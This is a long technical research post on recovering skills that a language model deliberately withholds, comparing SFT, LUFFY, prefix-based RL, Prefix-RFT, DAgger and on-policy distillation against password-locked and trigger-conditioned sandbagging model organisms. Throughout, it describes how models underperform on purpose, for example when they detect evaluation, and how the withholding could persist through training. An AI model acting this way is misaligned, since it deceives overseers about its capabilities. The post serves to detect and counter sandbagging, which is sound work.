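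There is good evidence that some of these locks are shallow. Le and colleagues opened their password locks without any fine-tuning, by setting one internal quantity in each of five layers to the value it has when the password is present. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. Jang and colleagues found that small random changes to the weights partly restored their coding organism's performance. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even training on the weak model's bad answers slightly improved scores on two of their four tasks, so the locks on those two tasks can't have been very robust.

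Le and colleagues also used RL to train models that withheld their skill while writing freely, rather than at a single answer token. In three of four runs, no edit of the same type recovered the skill without damaging the model's writing. They didn't report trying SFT on those models, so this shows only that withholding can be spread out, unlike in password locks.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested the objection more directly by comparing models locked after learning the whole task with models locked from the start of training. To make this feasible, they used models with only 18 million parameters and a toy task in which the model applies a sequence of simple functions to four digits. The models were trained to leave the digits unchanged for 16 of the 32 functions when the password was absent. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same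 level of performance. Among the models locked afterwards, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock.

The objection is right about the direction of the effect, and the effect was modest in this setting. If a real model needed four demonstrations instead of one, few developers would mind. But the toy models still followed a simple password rule, so the comparison shows what happens when a lock has been in place longer. It gives little evidence about a model that withholds behaviour for reasons it can apply to new situations.

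Greenblatt and colleagues list other ways a real case might be harder. The decision to withhold could depend on context in a much more complicated way. The good behaviour could also be less prominent inside the model than it is in a password-locked model, which the locking procedure trains to give strong answers when the password is present.

Deliberate withholding does help the developer in one way, though. A model that reliably scores below 25% on four-option questions has to identify the right answer to avoid it, so it still uses the knowledge it withholds. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore think their results are more informative about intentional sandbagging than about innocent failures to show a skill. The exception is a strategy that ignores the question. Jang and colleagues' most resistant multiple-choice model organism always picked the shortest answer, which requires no knowledge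 of biology.

The gradient from imitation is just as strong on a token that a model avoids for its own reasons as on one that a researcher trained it to avoid. How far the change spreads might differ, because a model with one rule has only that rule to unlearn, while a model with a motive might learn to do the demonstrated task properly and keep withholding on others. It is therefore reasonable to expect good demonstrations to restore a withheld skill on tasks very similar to the demonstrated ones. The tiny numbers of examples in these experiments are better treated as a lower bound on how many are needed.

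### Running the training

In the password-lock experiments, four good demonstrations worked about as well as 512 for tasks with long answers. Multiplying by four to allow for the penalty seen in the toy models gives 16 demonstrations, which would cost about $6,300 at the average value of a professional task in *GDPval*. For multiple-choice questions, the same multiplier raises the number needed from a few hundred to a thousand or more, but each example needs only a correct letter.

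More examples also make the outcome more predictable. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned models that a prompt had told to underperform, and repeated each run five times. Accuracy on MMLU, with the standard deviation between runs, was as follows:

| Demonstrations | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.1% ± 9.4 | 63.6% ± 19.3 |
| 8 | 69.9% ± 1.8 | 66.0% ± 13.1 |
| 16 | 67.9% ± 3.3 | 73.8% ± 2.0 |

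With four examples, a single unlucky run could have made the Qwen model look far less capable than it was. More data hardly changed Mistral's average, but its results varied less between runs. A developer with few demonstrations should therefore repeat the training several times, with different examples if possible, and look at the best runs as well as the average, because even one run that brings out the skill on new problems shows that the model has it.

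Small sets of demonstrations need many passes. For sets of $k$ demonstrations, with $k$ below 256, Greenblatt and colleagues tried $256/k$, $512/k$ and $1024/k$ passes, which is 16, 32 or 64 passes for 16 demonstrations. For larger sets, they tried one, two and four passes. They used a low learning rate, which was ten times lower for MMLU than for the tasks with long answers.

The demonstrations also have to include the contexts where the model withholds the behaviour. Suppose the model takes the right action with probability 0.95 in ordinary contexts and one in a million when it thinks it is being evaluated. By the formula above, an ordinary example pushes with a strength of 0.05 and an evaluation example with a strength of almost 1. Training only on ordinary contexts would leave the withholding almost unchanged, and the developer might conclude that the model wasn't withholding anything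 more.

A developer can easily remove the trigger from the demonstrations by accident. The trigger for Jang and colleagues' coding organism was a line of code that loads Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. A developer who tidied the demonstrations by deleting unused imports would have deleted that line too. When the trigger is unknown, the developer can vary anything that might distinguish a test from ordinary use, such as the system prompt, file names, tools and stated purpose of the work. Including some clearly ordinary contexts also helps preserve the model's normal performance.

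The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop, because a model trained on 16 examples for dozens of passes can memorise the text, and the loss will fall a long way whether or not the skill has come back. The developer should test saved versions of the model on new problems, score ordinary and suspect contexts separately, and keep training until the score in suspect contexts has stopped rising over several checks. If the model already does well in ordinary contexts, its score there is a target for the suspect ones. It is best to choose the stopping point with one set of problems and report the result on another.

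It also helps to track more than one task. Jang and colleagues' biology model had recovered on its original questions after 10 steps but took up to 60 on the virology test. A developer who watched only the first score might have stopped while part of the skill was still hidden.

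## Adding off-policy trajectories to reinforcement learning

SFT can bring back a withheld skill, but it teaches only what the demonstrations contain. A developer who wants the model's best work on many problems without demonstrations will usually want RL as well. The demonstrations then only need to put the withheld behaviour into the training data often enough for RL to reinforce it.

Developers can combine the two in several ways:

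- *SFT before RL.* The model trains on the demonstrations, and ordinary RL starts from the result.
- *A demonstration in the group.* The model makes seven attempts at a problem instead of eight, and a demonstration takes the eighth place.
- *Prefixes.* The model receives the opening part of a demonstration, called a prefix, and continues from there.
- *An imitation loss throughout.* Every RL update also includes some SFT.
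- *Pooled attempts.* Several models try the same task, and all of them train on the best attempt.

Most of the evidence comes from models that genuinely failed at hard mathematics problems. Jang and colleagues studied models that withheld skills, but recovered those skills with SFT alone. The methods' success on genuine failures doesn't show that they would work on withholding, and some have features that would make them less effective against it.

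### SFT before RL

Redwood Research suggests SFT on good human examples as a basic starting point, because the model then has to explore strategies at least as good as the humans'. In the two-option example from the previous section, nine steps of imitation removed the need for almost a million steps of RL.

RL learns from differences between attempts, but a model trained to imitate a small set of demonstrations may write nearly the same thing every time, leaving RL too little variety to learn from. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, fine-tuned a model on correct solutions to problems it almost never solved, then ran RL. Fine-tuning raised its success rate on single attempts, but after about 100 RL steps the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell.

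In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on human-written solutions. After many passes, the model had memorised the solutions and explored little. When they stopped training early, it couldn't write reliably in either its own style or the humans'.

These models had to learn something they couldn't do. A withholding model has less to learn, so a developer can probably stop SFT much sooner, before loss of variety becomes a problem. If the skill appears in one attempt in ten, about 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one example of it. If it appears in one in a hundred, about 8% of groups will, which still provides plenty of examples over a run with thousands of groups.

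### One demonstration among seven failures

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that mixes demonstrations directly into RL. For each problem, the model makes seven attempts and the trainer adds one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The grader scores all eight together.

Suppose the model fails all seven times and the demonstration succeeds. GRPO calculates advantages as if all eight attempts were the model's own, so the demonstration gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. LUFFY leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so its advantages are the differences from the mean reward of 0.125, which are +0.875 and −0.125. The ratio between them is the same as in GRPO.

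The demonstration also helps against a model that does mediocre work on purpose. If seven attempts get half marks and a demonstration gets full marks, GRPO's advantages are again −0.38 and +2.65, so the mediocre attempts now count as below average.

The demonstration's influence fades automatically as the model improves. If four of the model's seven attempts succeed, the demonstration's advantage falls to about +0.77, and if all seven succeed, it falls to zero. This is convenient when the developer only cares about the score. But if the model gets the full score while avoiding a particular behaviour, the demonstration has no advantage over the model's own attempts and does nothing to correct this.

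Making the seven failures less likely barely raises the probability of a withheld behaviour. In a simplified model where training moves each option's logit separately, when one failure loses probability, the other options gain it in proportion to how likely they already are, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability gains about a millionth of what the failure loses. Recovery therefore depends on how strongly the update reinforces the demonstration.

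### The exact correction brings the problem back

The RL update assumes that the model wrote the trajectories it trains on. When they come from somewhere else, the standard correction multiplies each one by an *importance weight*, the model's probability of the trajectory divided by its source's probability. Writing $\mu$ for the source, the average update becomes

$$\sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{\mu(\tau \mid x)}\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \sum_{\tau} \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x).$$

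Importance weighting corrects for off-policy data by multiplying each trajectory's contribution to the update by the model's probability of producing it, divided by the source's probability of producing it. In expectation, the source's probability cancels, provided the source could have produced every trajectory that contributes to the on-policy update. The result is the on-policy update, which weights each trajectory by the model's own probability of producing it. Because the model rarely produces the behaviour it withholds, the corrected update gives that behaviour little weight, which is the problem the demonstrations were meant to fix.

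Take a single decisive token, the point where a solution either starts using the withheld skill or turns away from it. If the model gives that token a probability of one in a million and the demonstrator gives it 0.1, the importance weight is

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.1} = 0.00001.$$

The demonstrator writes the token in one attempt out of ten, so the average push per attempt is a millionth of full strength, the same as if the model had been sampling itself. The demonstrations remove the element of luck but don't increase the total push. The model gets a tiny push about every ten attempts instead of a full-strength push once in a million attempts on average.

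SFT omits the correction, which is equivalent to using a weight of 1. The resulting update is a badly biased estimate of the on-policy update, but the on-policy update is a poor target for a developer whose model is withholding behaviour.

### LUFFY's shaped weight

Yan and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem. In an early version of LUFFY with an ordinary importance weight, training reinforced the demonstrated tokens that were already likely under the model and did little to reinforce the unlikely ones, which may have been the ones it most needed to learn. The model's outputs also soon lost their variety. It averaged 44.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, slightly below the 45.5% for RL without demonstrations.

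Their solution was to pass the importance weight $x$ through a shaping function,

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{x + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1.$$

They also set the demonstrator's probability to 1 in practice, partly because the two models may split text into different tokens. The ratio $x$ is then simply $p$, the probability that the trained model gives to the demonstrated token. Training follows the slope of $f$, so the weight that multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log p$ is

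$$f'(p)\,p = \frac{0.1\,p}{(p + 0.1)^2}.$$

The table compares this with the alternatives, before any is multiplied by the advantage. The exact weight assumes the demonstrator gives the token a probability of 0.1.

| Model's probability of the token | SFT | Exact importance weight | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
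| 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

Shaping makes the push on a very unlikely token about ten times stronger, but for a token with a probability of one in a million, the push is still 100,000 times weaker than under SFT. In the two-option example, with an advantage of 1, raising that token's probability to one half would take about 100,000 steps with LUFFY's weight, compared with 15 for SFT. Starting from one in a thousand, it would take about 127 steps, compared with 8 for SFT and 1,013 for RL. So LUFFY helps with fairly unlikely tokens, but not much with those the model almost never writes.

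In practice, shaping still raised the benchmark average from 44.4% to 47.8%, and removing GRPO's limit on how far each update can move the model raised it further, to 50.1%. Yan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems that were too hard for it. Its reward collapsed to zero under ordinary RL but rose steadily with LUFFY.

This seems to closely resemble a recovery from exploration hacking, but the difficulty was probably distributed differently across tokens. LUFFY weights each token separately. If a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 0.9 at every token, the model would produce the whole solution about once in $10^{46}$ attempts, yet LUFFY gives each token a reasonable weight of 0.09. An honest failure can easily look like this, with many slightly unfamiliar steps. A withholding model might instead assign high probability to every token in the solution except the one that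 commits it to using the skill. LUFFY would then mostly train tokens the model was already likely to produce.

A smaller $\gamma$ would shift the weight toward rarer tokens. The weight peaks at 0.25 when $p$ equals $\gamma$, so setting $\gamma$ to one in a million would give a large weight to a decisive token with about that probability. But it would also cut the weight of a token at 0.1 to about 0.00001, and the decisive token's own weight would fall as it became more likely. Yan and colleagues tried five values between 0.05 and 0.5, and 0.1 worked best, though their model was failing honestly rather than withholding ability. Running a little SFT first seems simpler. Once the decisive token has reached a probability of one in a hundred, LUFFY's ordinary weight is 0.083, which is large enough to train with.

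### Starting partway through a demonstration

Using demonstration prefixes avoids the need for importance weights. The trainer puts the first part of a demonstration into the prompt, the model writes the rest, and RL trains only on what the model wrote. If the model struggles to choose the right approach, a prefix that already follows that approach can make success fairly likely.

Setlur and colleagues took 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times each, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, then ran RL on the 3,000 problems with these prefixes attached, together with the 1,000 originals. The resulting model was about 45 percentage points more accurate on the original problems, without any prefix, than one trained with SFT and then RL. The method was also about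 twice as compute-efficient, even counting the initial sampling. Sampling for a correct solution would be hopeless with a model that withholds thoroughly, but prefixes from a different model, Qwen3-4B, worked about as well.

Qu and colleagues used prefixes of human solutions, along with an instruction to study the partial solution and build on it. For each problem, they chose the shortest of several evenly spaced prefixes that led the original model to at least one success. They then trained on equal numbers of guided and unguided problems. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and it had failed every problem 128 times. Its results on these problems without guidance were as follows:

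| Training | Success rate per attempt | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| RL | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| RL with prefixes | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

When Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easy problems to the run, the success rate per attempt on the hard problems fell to 2.2% without prefixes but stayed at 14.0% with them. They attribute the fall to *ray interference*, the tendency of RL to keep improving on tasks that already earn reward at the expense of the others. A developer looking for a withheld skill could see the same effect if they mix the tasks on which they suspect withholding with many that the model does willingly.

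Practice with a prefix can improve a model's performance without one only because the two situations share parameters. Training never directly raises the probability of the prefix, so even a decisive token inside it gets a weight of zero. If the model stored separate probabilities for every situation, learning to finish a solution could not change how it starts one.

Setlur and colleagues found this transfer even when they trained only on prefixed problems. It was slower with very long prefixes, where a measurable gain on the original problems could take up to 800 steps. The strategies the model used with and without a prefix also changed together during training. On one problem, many of the prefixes contained the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially mentioned it in almost 90% of its continuations. RL steadily reduced this share and favoured Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared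 in under 2%, so the reward, rather than the demonstration, determined what the model learned.

Qu and colleagues tested the transfer from guided to unguided problems by telling the model to continue the partial solution without repeating or referring to anything in it. The model did better on guided problems than with the original instruction, but improved less on unguided ones. They think transfer works partly because a reasoning model goes back over earlier steps, and so practises from points it could plausibly reach by itself.

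A withholding model might behave like the model with the changed instruction, doing well whenever it gets a prefix and continuing to fail when it doesn't. This is a realistic concern because Jang and colleagues' model organisms had already learned from RL in some contexts while not improving in others. The model could also deliberately do badly in the part it writes after the prefix. A longer prefix leaves it fewer chances to do this but slows transfer. It is probably sensible to mix prefix lengths and to score attempts without a prefix separately, since a high overall reward could come entirely from attempts with one.

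### Training on the prefix as well

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines prefixes with the group method. In Prefix-RFT, one attempt in each group starts with a prefix and the model writes the rest. If the combined attempt scores well, training reinforces the prefix along with the continuation. The prefixes are long at first, and shorter ones become more common as training goes on.

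The weight on the prefix tokens is the ordinary PPO ratio, which compares the current model with a slightly older version of it rather than with the demonstrator. The ratio starts at 1 however unlikely the token is, so a decisive token with a probability of one in a million still gets full weight. PPO also *clips* the update, so a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a common choice, a token could go from one in a million to one half in about 72 batches, if every batch included it and raised its probability by the full 20%.

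Prefix-RFT would be very promising for recovering withheld behaviour without its token filter. Huang and colleagues found that unlikely demonstration tokens could dominate the update, so they train only on the prefix tokens where the model is most uncertain about what comes next. This excludes "confident mismatches", where the model is sure of one continuation and the demonstration has another. A withheld skill may produce such mismatches. If the model is almost certain to take one particular bad approach, the filter removes the token that needs training, though the token may survive if the model is undecided between several bad approaches. Anyone using Prefix-RFT against withholding should probably turn the filter off, at least at the start, and accept a less stable run.

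### An imitation loss throughout

A developer can also add the SFT loss to every RL update, with a strength $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta).$$

The imitation part gives each demonstrated token a weight of $\lambda$ regardless of how unlikely it is. Even with $\lambda = 0.01$, the push on a token with a probability of one in a million is a thousand times stronger than LUFFY's. In the two-option example, the demonstrated option would take about 1,500 steps to reach a probability of one half.

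In the experiments on honest failures, however, this was the least successful way of using the demonstrations on mathematics. Huang and colleagues compared it with the other methods, using one model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and about 46,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The average scores were:

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 15.4% |
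| RL | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| SFT | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| RL with an imitation loss | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 58.4% |

Yan and colleagues, who ran the same comparison without Prefix-RFT, observed that the model trained with the imitation loss started writing even longer answers than the demonstrations. It seemed to be copying their surface style. An existing method, UFT, which applies a small, fixed imitation loss to a prefix and RL to the rest, did better, scoring 44.2% on mathematics, but was still worse than RL alone.

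The ranking could easily be different for a withholding model. LUFFY and Prefix-RFT do well partly because they limit how strongly they push the model to imitate tokens it finds very unlikely. That makes sense when those tokens reflect another model's habits, but a withheld skill may depend on tokens the model finds unlikely. The scores also measure how much a model learned in total, whereas a developer looking for a withheld skill may only need the model to start using it.

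### Bias, variance and stability

All these choices trade off bias, variance and stability. An exact importance weight for a whole trajectory is unbiased, but it is the product of the ratios for every token. Over 1,000 tokens, ratios of 0.9 multiply to about $10^{-46}$ and ratios of 1.1 to about $10^{41}$. Most trajectories would have almost no weight, while an occasional one would outweigh the rest of the batch.

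Setlur and colleagues judged this variance too high, so their comparison run used a separate, clipped weight for each token. This introduced some bias, and the run was still unstable. Many weights were as small as 0.001, and the updates were noisy and at one point spiked in size. Training on continuations from prefixes gave larger updates with less noise.

LUFFY makes the update more biased to keep it stable. It fixes the demonstrator's probability at 1, so no token's ratio can exceed 1 and a single demonstration can't make the update extremely large. Qu and colleagues still could not get LUFFY to train stably on their hard problems with human solutions.

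Yan and colleagues also prove that their weighted update converges, but this is of little use here because it only means that training approaches a point where the update is small. A model that withholds a skill thoroughly already starts near such a point, since its probability of using the skill multiplies the update. The bound also depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. If weights range from 1 down to one in a million, the number of steps needed for the same guarantee grows by a factor of a million.

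Loosening the limits on RL updates isn't a substitute for demonstrations. Qu and colleagues raised the clipping limit so that rare successes could change the model more, and separately rewarded the model for more varied output. Both changes made the output much more random, but neither noticeably increased the number of problems the model could solve.

When a model withholds a skill, bias is the easiest of the three to accept, since an unbiased update barely affects that skill. Instability is a drawback, but the developer may not have to tolerate it for long. Jang and colleagues' models needed only 10 to 100 steps of SFT, so a short stage of strong imitation followed by RL is a reasonable default.

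### When the imitation stops

Once the developer stops imitation training, either the reward sustains the recovered behaviour or the model goes back to withholding it. If the skill appears in one attempt in ten and earns more reward than the alternatives, GRPO will keep making it more likely. To withhold the skill again, the model would have to avoid it almost completely, because GRPO would reinforce the attempts that used it.

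But a developer can undo the recovery by accident if the run includes GRPO's penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Suppose that reward is 1 for using the skill and 0 otherwise, and that the penalty has strength $\beta$. The best policy under this objective has

$$\frac{p}{1 - p} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{1/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability of using the skill. If the reference is the original withholding model, at one in a million, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $p$ settles at about 2%, even if SFT had raised it much higher. If the reference is the model after SFT, with $p_{\text{ref}}$ at one half, $p$ settles above 99.9%. The developer should therefore reset the reference model after SFT or drop the penalty, as Yan and colleagues and Qu and colleagues did.

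The demonstrations should also use the same system prompts and tools as the RL tasks. Otherwise, the skill may be as rare at the start of RL as it was before the demonstrations. Other tasks may interfere with learning the skill too, as easy problems did in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

Phasing out demonstrations gradually gives the developer more warning than removing them abruptly. LUFFY reduces the demonstration's influence as the model's own attempts improve, and Prefix-RFT shortens the prefixes. With either method, the most useful number to watch is the success rate of unaided attempts. If it falls as the help is reduced, the developer can restore the demonstrations before the model shows the skill too rarely for RL to reinforce it.

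### Training every model on the best attempt

Redwood Research's proposal for pooling attempts can also be used in RL. Suppose four models each make two attempts at a task and one of the eight succeeds. The advantages are again −0.38 and +2.65. For the model that succeeded, this is ordinary on-policy training. For the other three, the successful attempt is a demonstration, so the choice of weight matters as much as before. If the successful model gave the decisive token a probability of 0.1 and another model gives it one in a million, an exact importance weight leaves the second model almost unchanged. For pooling to work, all four models have to train on the successful attempt at close to full weight.

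Redwood Research suggests that a single slip could then lead to others. If training on the successful attempt made the model withhold a little less, it would try other behaviours it had been avoiding, RL would reinforce those, and so on. To keep withholding, models in a pool would have to agree again on what to avoid after every slip.

There is little evidence for such a cascade. RL on password-locked models needed a moderate number of samples, which Redwood Research takes as some evidence against a rapid cascade. Its test of RL after mediocre demonstrations was inconclusive. Those models probably didn't understand that they were underperforming, so a model that withholds on purpose might respond differently. It could generalise faster, because a single decision causes all of its withholding, or it could keep withholding everything except the behaviour already exposed.

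## When demonstrations differ from the model's own work or from the tasks that matter

Demonstrations usually cover only some of the situations, tasks and contexts that the developer cares about. The model will get into situations the demonstrator never reached and face tasks nobody demonstrated, and it may be able to tell training from real use. For any of these reasons, the model may still withhold part of a skill after training seemed to work.

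### Small departures from the demonstrator

Someone who is good at a task makes few mistakes, so their demonstrations show little about how to recover from them. Suppose expert programmers run the tests after every change and never leave a program broken for long. A model trained on their work makes a mistake that they wouldn't have made, and sees an error message that appears in none of the demonstrations. It is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from anything it trained on.

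Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly these errors can compound. Suppose a model trained by imitation departs from the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps, measured in situations the expert reaches. If each step can cost at most 1, the model's extra cost over a task of $T$ steps can be as high as

$$T^2 \epsilon.$$

The square appears because a longer task gives the model more chances to go wrong and also leaves more steps to spoil afterwards.

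If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it stays on course through a 50-step task in about 60% of attempts. If it never recovers after going off course, it loses about 11 of the 50 steps on average. In a 100-step task, it stays on course in only 37% of attempts and loses about 37 steps on average. A model that recovered immediately from every mistake would lose, on average, half a step in the shorter task and one step in the longer one.

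Withholding could make this worse. SFT raises the probability of the withheld behaviour most directly in the situations that the demonstrations contain. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may still be most likely to hold back, so an unintentional mistake could lead it into a situation where it still withholds.

To check for this mismatch, the developer can score the model's next step in two sets of situations, one from demonstrations kept out of training and one from the model's own attempts. If the model does well in the first set and badly in the second, the mismatch is hurting its performance. The developer can also look at when the model first departs from the demonstrated behaviour. With a constant 1% chance per step, first departures would be spread fairly evenly over the attempt. If most attempts instead go wrong at the same kind of step, such as when the model has to use a security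 hole, compounding error is a poor explanation and the model may still be withholding.

### Do longer tasks need many more demonstrations?

The bound above treats the error rate as fixed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how well a model does with a given number of demonstrations, and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They analysed the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the model's expected shortfall in reward is at most about

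$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the highest total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could learn. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the only reward is for passing or failing at the end, $R$ is 1 however long the task is. If every step can earn a reward of 1, $R$ equals the number of steps, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square.

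The improvement comes from comparing whole trajectories instead of adding up the errors at each step. In the earlier example, keeping 60% of 500-step attempts on course requires an error rate of about 0.1% per step. Foster and colleagues' result implies that longer tasks don't necessarily need more demonstrations to reach the lower error rate they require, roughly because longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from.

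They tested this on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where the shortfall stayed level or fell slightly as the tasks got longer. In simplified language generation experiments, task length again made little difference, although those results were less clear-cut.

One condition of the result is that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without extra assumptions, no method can avoid the squared dependence on length, even if the learner can consult the expert during its attempts. Real demonstrators also vary in what they do, and for such experts Foster and colleagues find that the squared dependence can return when every step earns reward, unless mistakes are recoverable.

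The model must also be able to reproduce the expert's policy. A withholding model already has the skill, which helps, but it may still be unable to copy a particular demonstrator. This seems to have happened with the reference critiques in the password-lock experiments.

On balance, a developer whose tasks end in a pass or fail shouldn't assume that long tasks require enormous numbers of demonstrations. But the arithmetic of the 50-step example still holds, and if the model departs from the demonstrator at 1% of steps, it needs to be able to continue the task from there.

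### Correcting the model where it goes wrong

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested on video games and handwriting recognition. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model attempt the task, and record what the expert would have done in each situation it reached.
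3. Add these answers to all the earlier examples and train again.
4. Repeat, then keep the version that does best in validation.

The examples now include the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to. If the expert can always recover from a single mistake at a cost of at most $u$, a model with an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate, 50 steps and a recovery cost of 3, the extra cost is at most 1.5 steps, compared with at most 25 under the earlier bound. If mistakes can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

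DAgger suits withholding quite well, because the model's own attempts include the situations it gets into by holding back. The trajectory edits described earlier apply the same idea to a single step. But the model's actions also determine which situations the expert sees. If the model deletes a necessary file at the second step of a 50-step task, the expert may have nothing useful to add to the remaining 48 steps. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some of the actions during the model's attempts, and fewer in each round. This would help keep a withholding model's attempts in situations where the skill is still usable.

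A round of 100 attempts with 50 steps each requires 5,000 judgements from the expert. At one minute per judgement, a human would need more than 80 hours. A trusted model could do the same work much faster.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher assesses each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, presents the method as a descendant of DAgger that combines the detailed feedback of SFT with the relevance of on-policy RL.

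For each token $y_t$ that the student writes, the advantage is

$$\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is about +0.6. The teacher only has to read the attempt once, which is much cheaper than writing one.

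On-policy distillation can need far less data or compute than SFT or RL. Thinking Machines Lab started with a model that scored 60% on a mathematics competition after SFT on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, and the company estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken around two million prompts. Qwen3's developers reported 74.4% on the competition after 1,800 hours of processor time with on-policy distillation, against 67.6% after 17,920 hours of RL.

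The method partly reverses the original mismatch, because the teacher now has to judge text it would never have written. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that got stuck repeating itself while the teacher kept giving the repeated words high probability. The two models' probabilities also tended to diverge more later in an attempt. In Thinking Machines Lab's illustration, the teacher didn't penalise a wrong final answer, since the answer followed predictably from earlier mistakes. If a withholding model commits to a bad plan early and then carries it out consistently, the teacher may give useful criticism only on the few tokens where the model committed to the plan.

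Differences in how the teacher and student divide text into tokens can also cause problems. When the teacher would split a word differently, it gives the student's first fragment a low probability even though the two models agree on the word. Fu and colleagues found that excluding the problematic special tokens raised the student's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.7%. The student had started at 28.2%, and the teacher scored 56.0%.

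The choice of teacher matters too. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) compared teachers made by giving the student more RL with teachers larger than the student. After 200 updates, students had closed 71% to 77% of the accuracy gap with the teachers made by more RL, but only 13% to 48% with the larger ones. Training with the larger teachers stalled while the student still differed from them considerably. Zhao and colleagues couldn't establish why, and SFT on the teacher's answers beforehand didn't help in the two cases where they tried it.

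These students stalled even though they weren't withholding anything, so a stall during distillation is weak evidence that a model is hiding a skill.

### Does the teacher's feedback reach a withheld token?

A teacher that scores only the tokens the student writes can't give a high score to a token the student never writes. Supplying the teacher's whole distribution, meaning its probability for every possible next token, is not enough on its own to solve this, because the result also depends on the direction in which training compares the teacher's distribution with the student's.

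The usual comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives a different result depending on which distribution comes first. Let $p_k$ be the student's probability for token $k$ and $q_k$ the teacher's. The two versions are

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}, \qquad \text{forward KL} = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

Most on-policy distillation uses reverse KL, which averages over what the student would write and so misses good options that the student doesn't sample. Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that minimising it amounts to SFT on the teacher's samples.

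*LEAF-OPD* (2026) and *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) both derive how strongly reverse KL pushes on the student's logit for a token $a$. The pushes are

$$\text{reverse KL: } p_a \left[ \text{KL} - \log \frac{p_a}{q_a} \right], \qquad \text{forward KL: } q_a - p_a,$$

where KL inside the brackets is the reverse KL itself. The factor $p_a$ in front is the same obstacle that stalled RL. It is there even when the teacher supplies its whole distribution.

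In the two-option example from the earlier sections, let the student use the withheld skill with a probability of one in a million and the teacher with a probability of 0.9. The results are then:

| Training signal | Average push on the withheld option | Steps to reach a probability of one half |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| Reverse KL, sampled tokens only | 0.000016 | 67,000 |
| Reverse KL, whole distribution | 0.000016 | 67,000 |
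| Forward KL, whole distribution | 0.9 | 17 |
| SFT on a demonstration | 1 | 15 |

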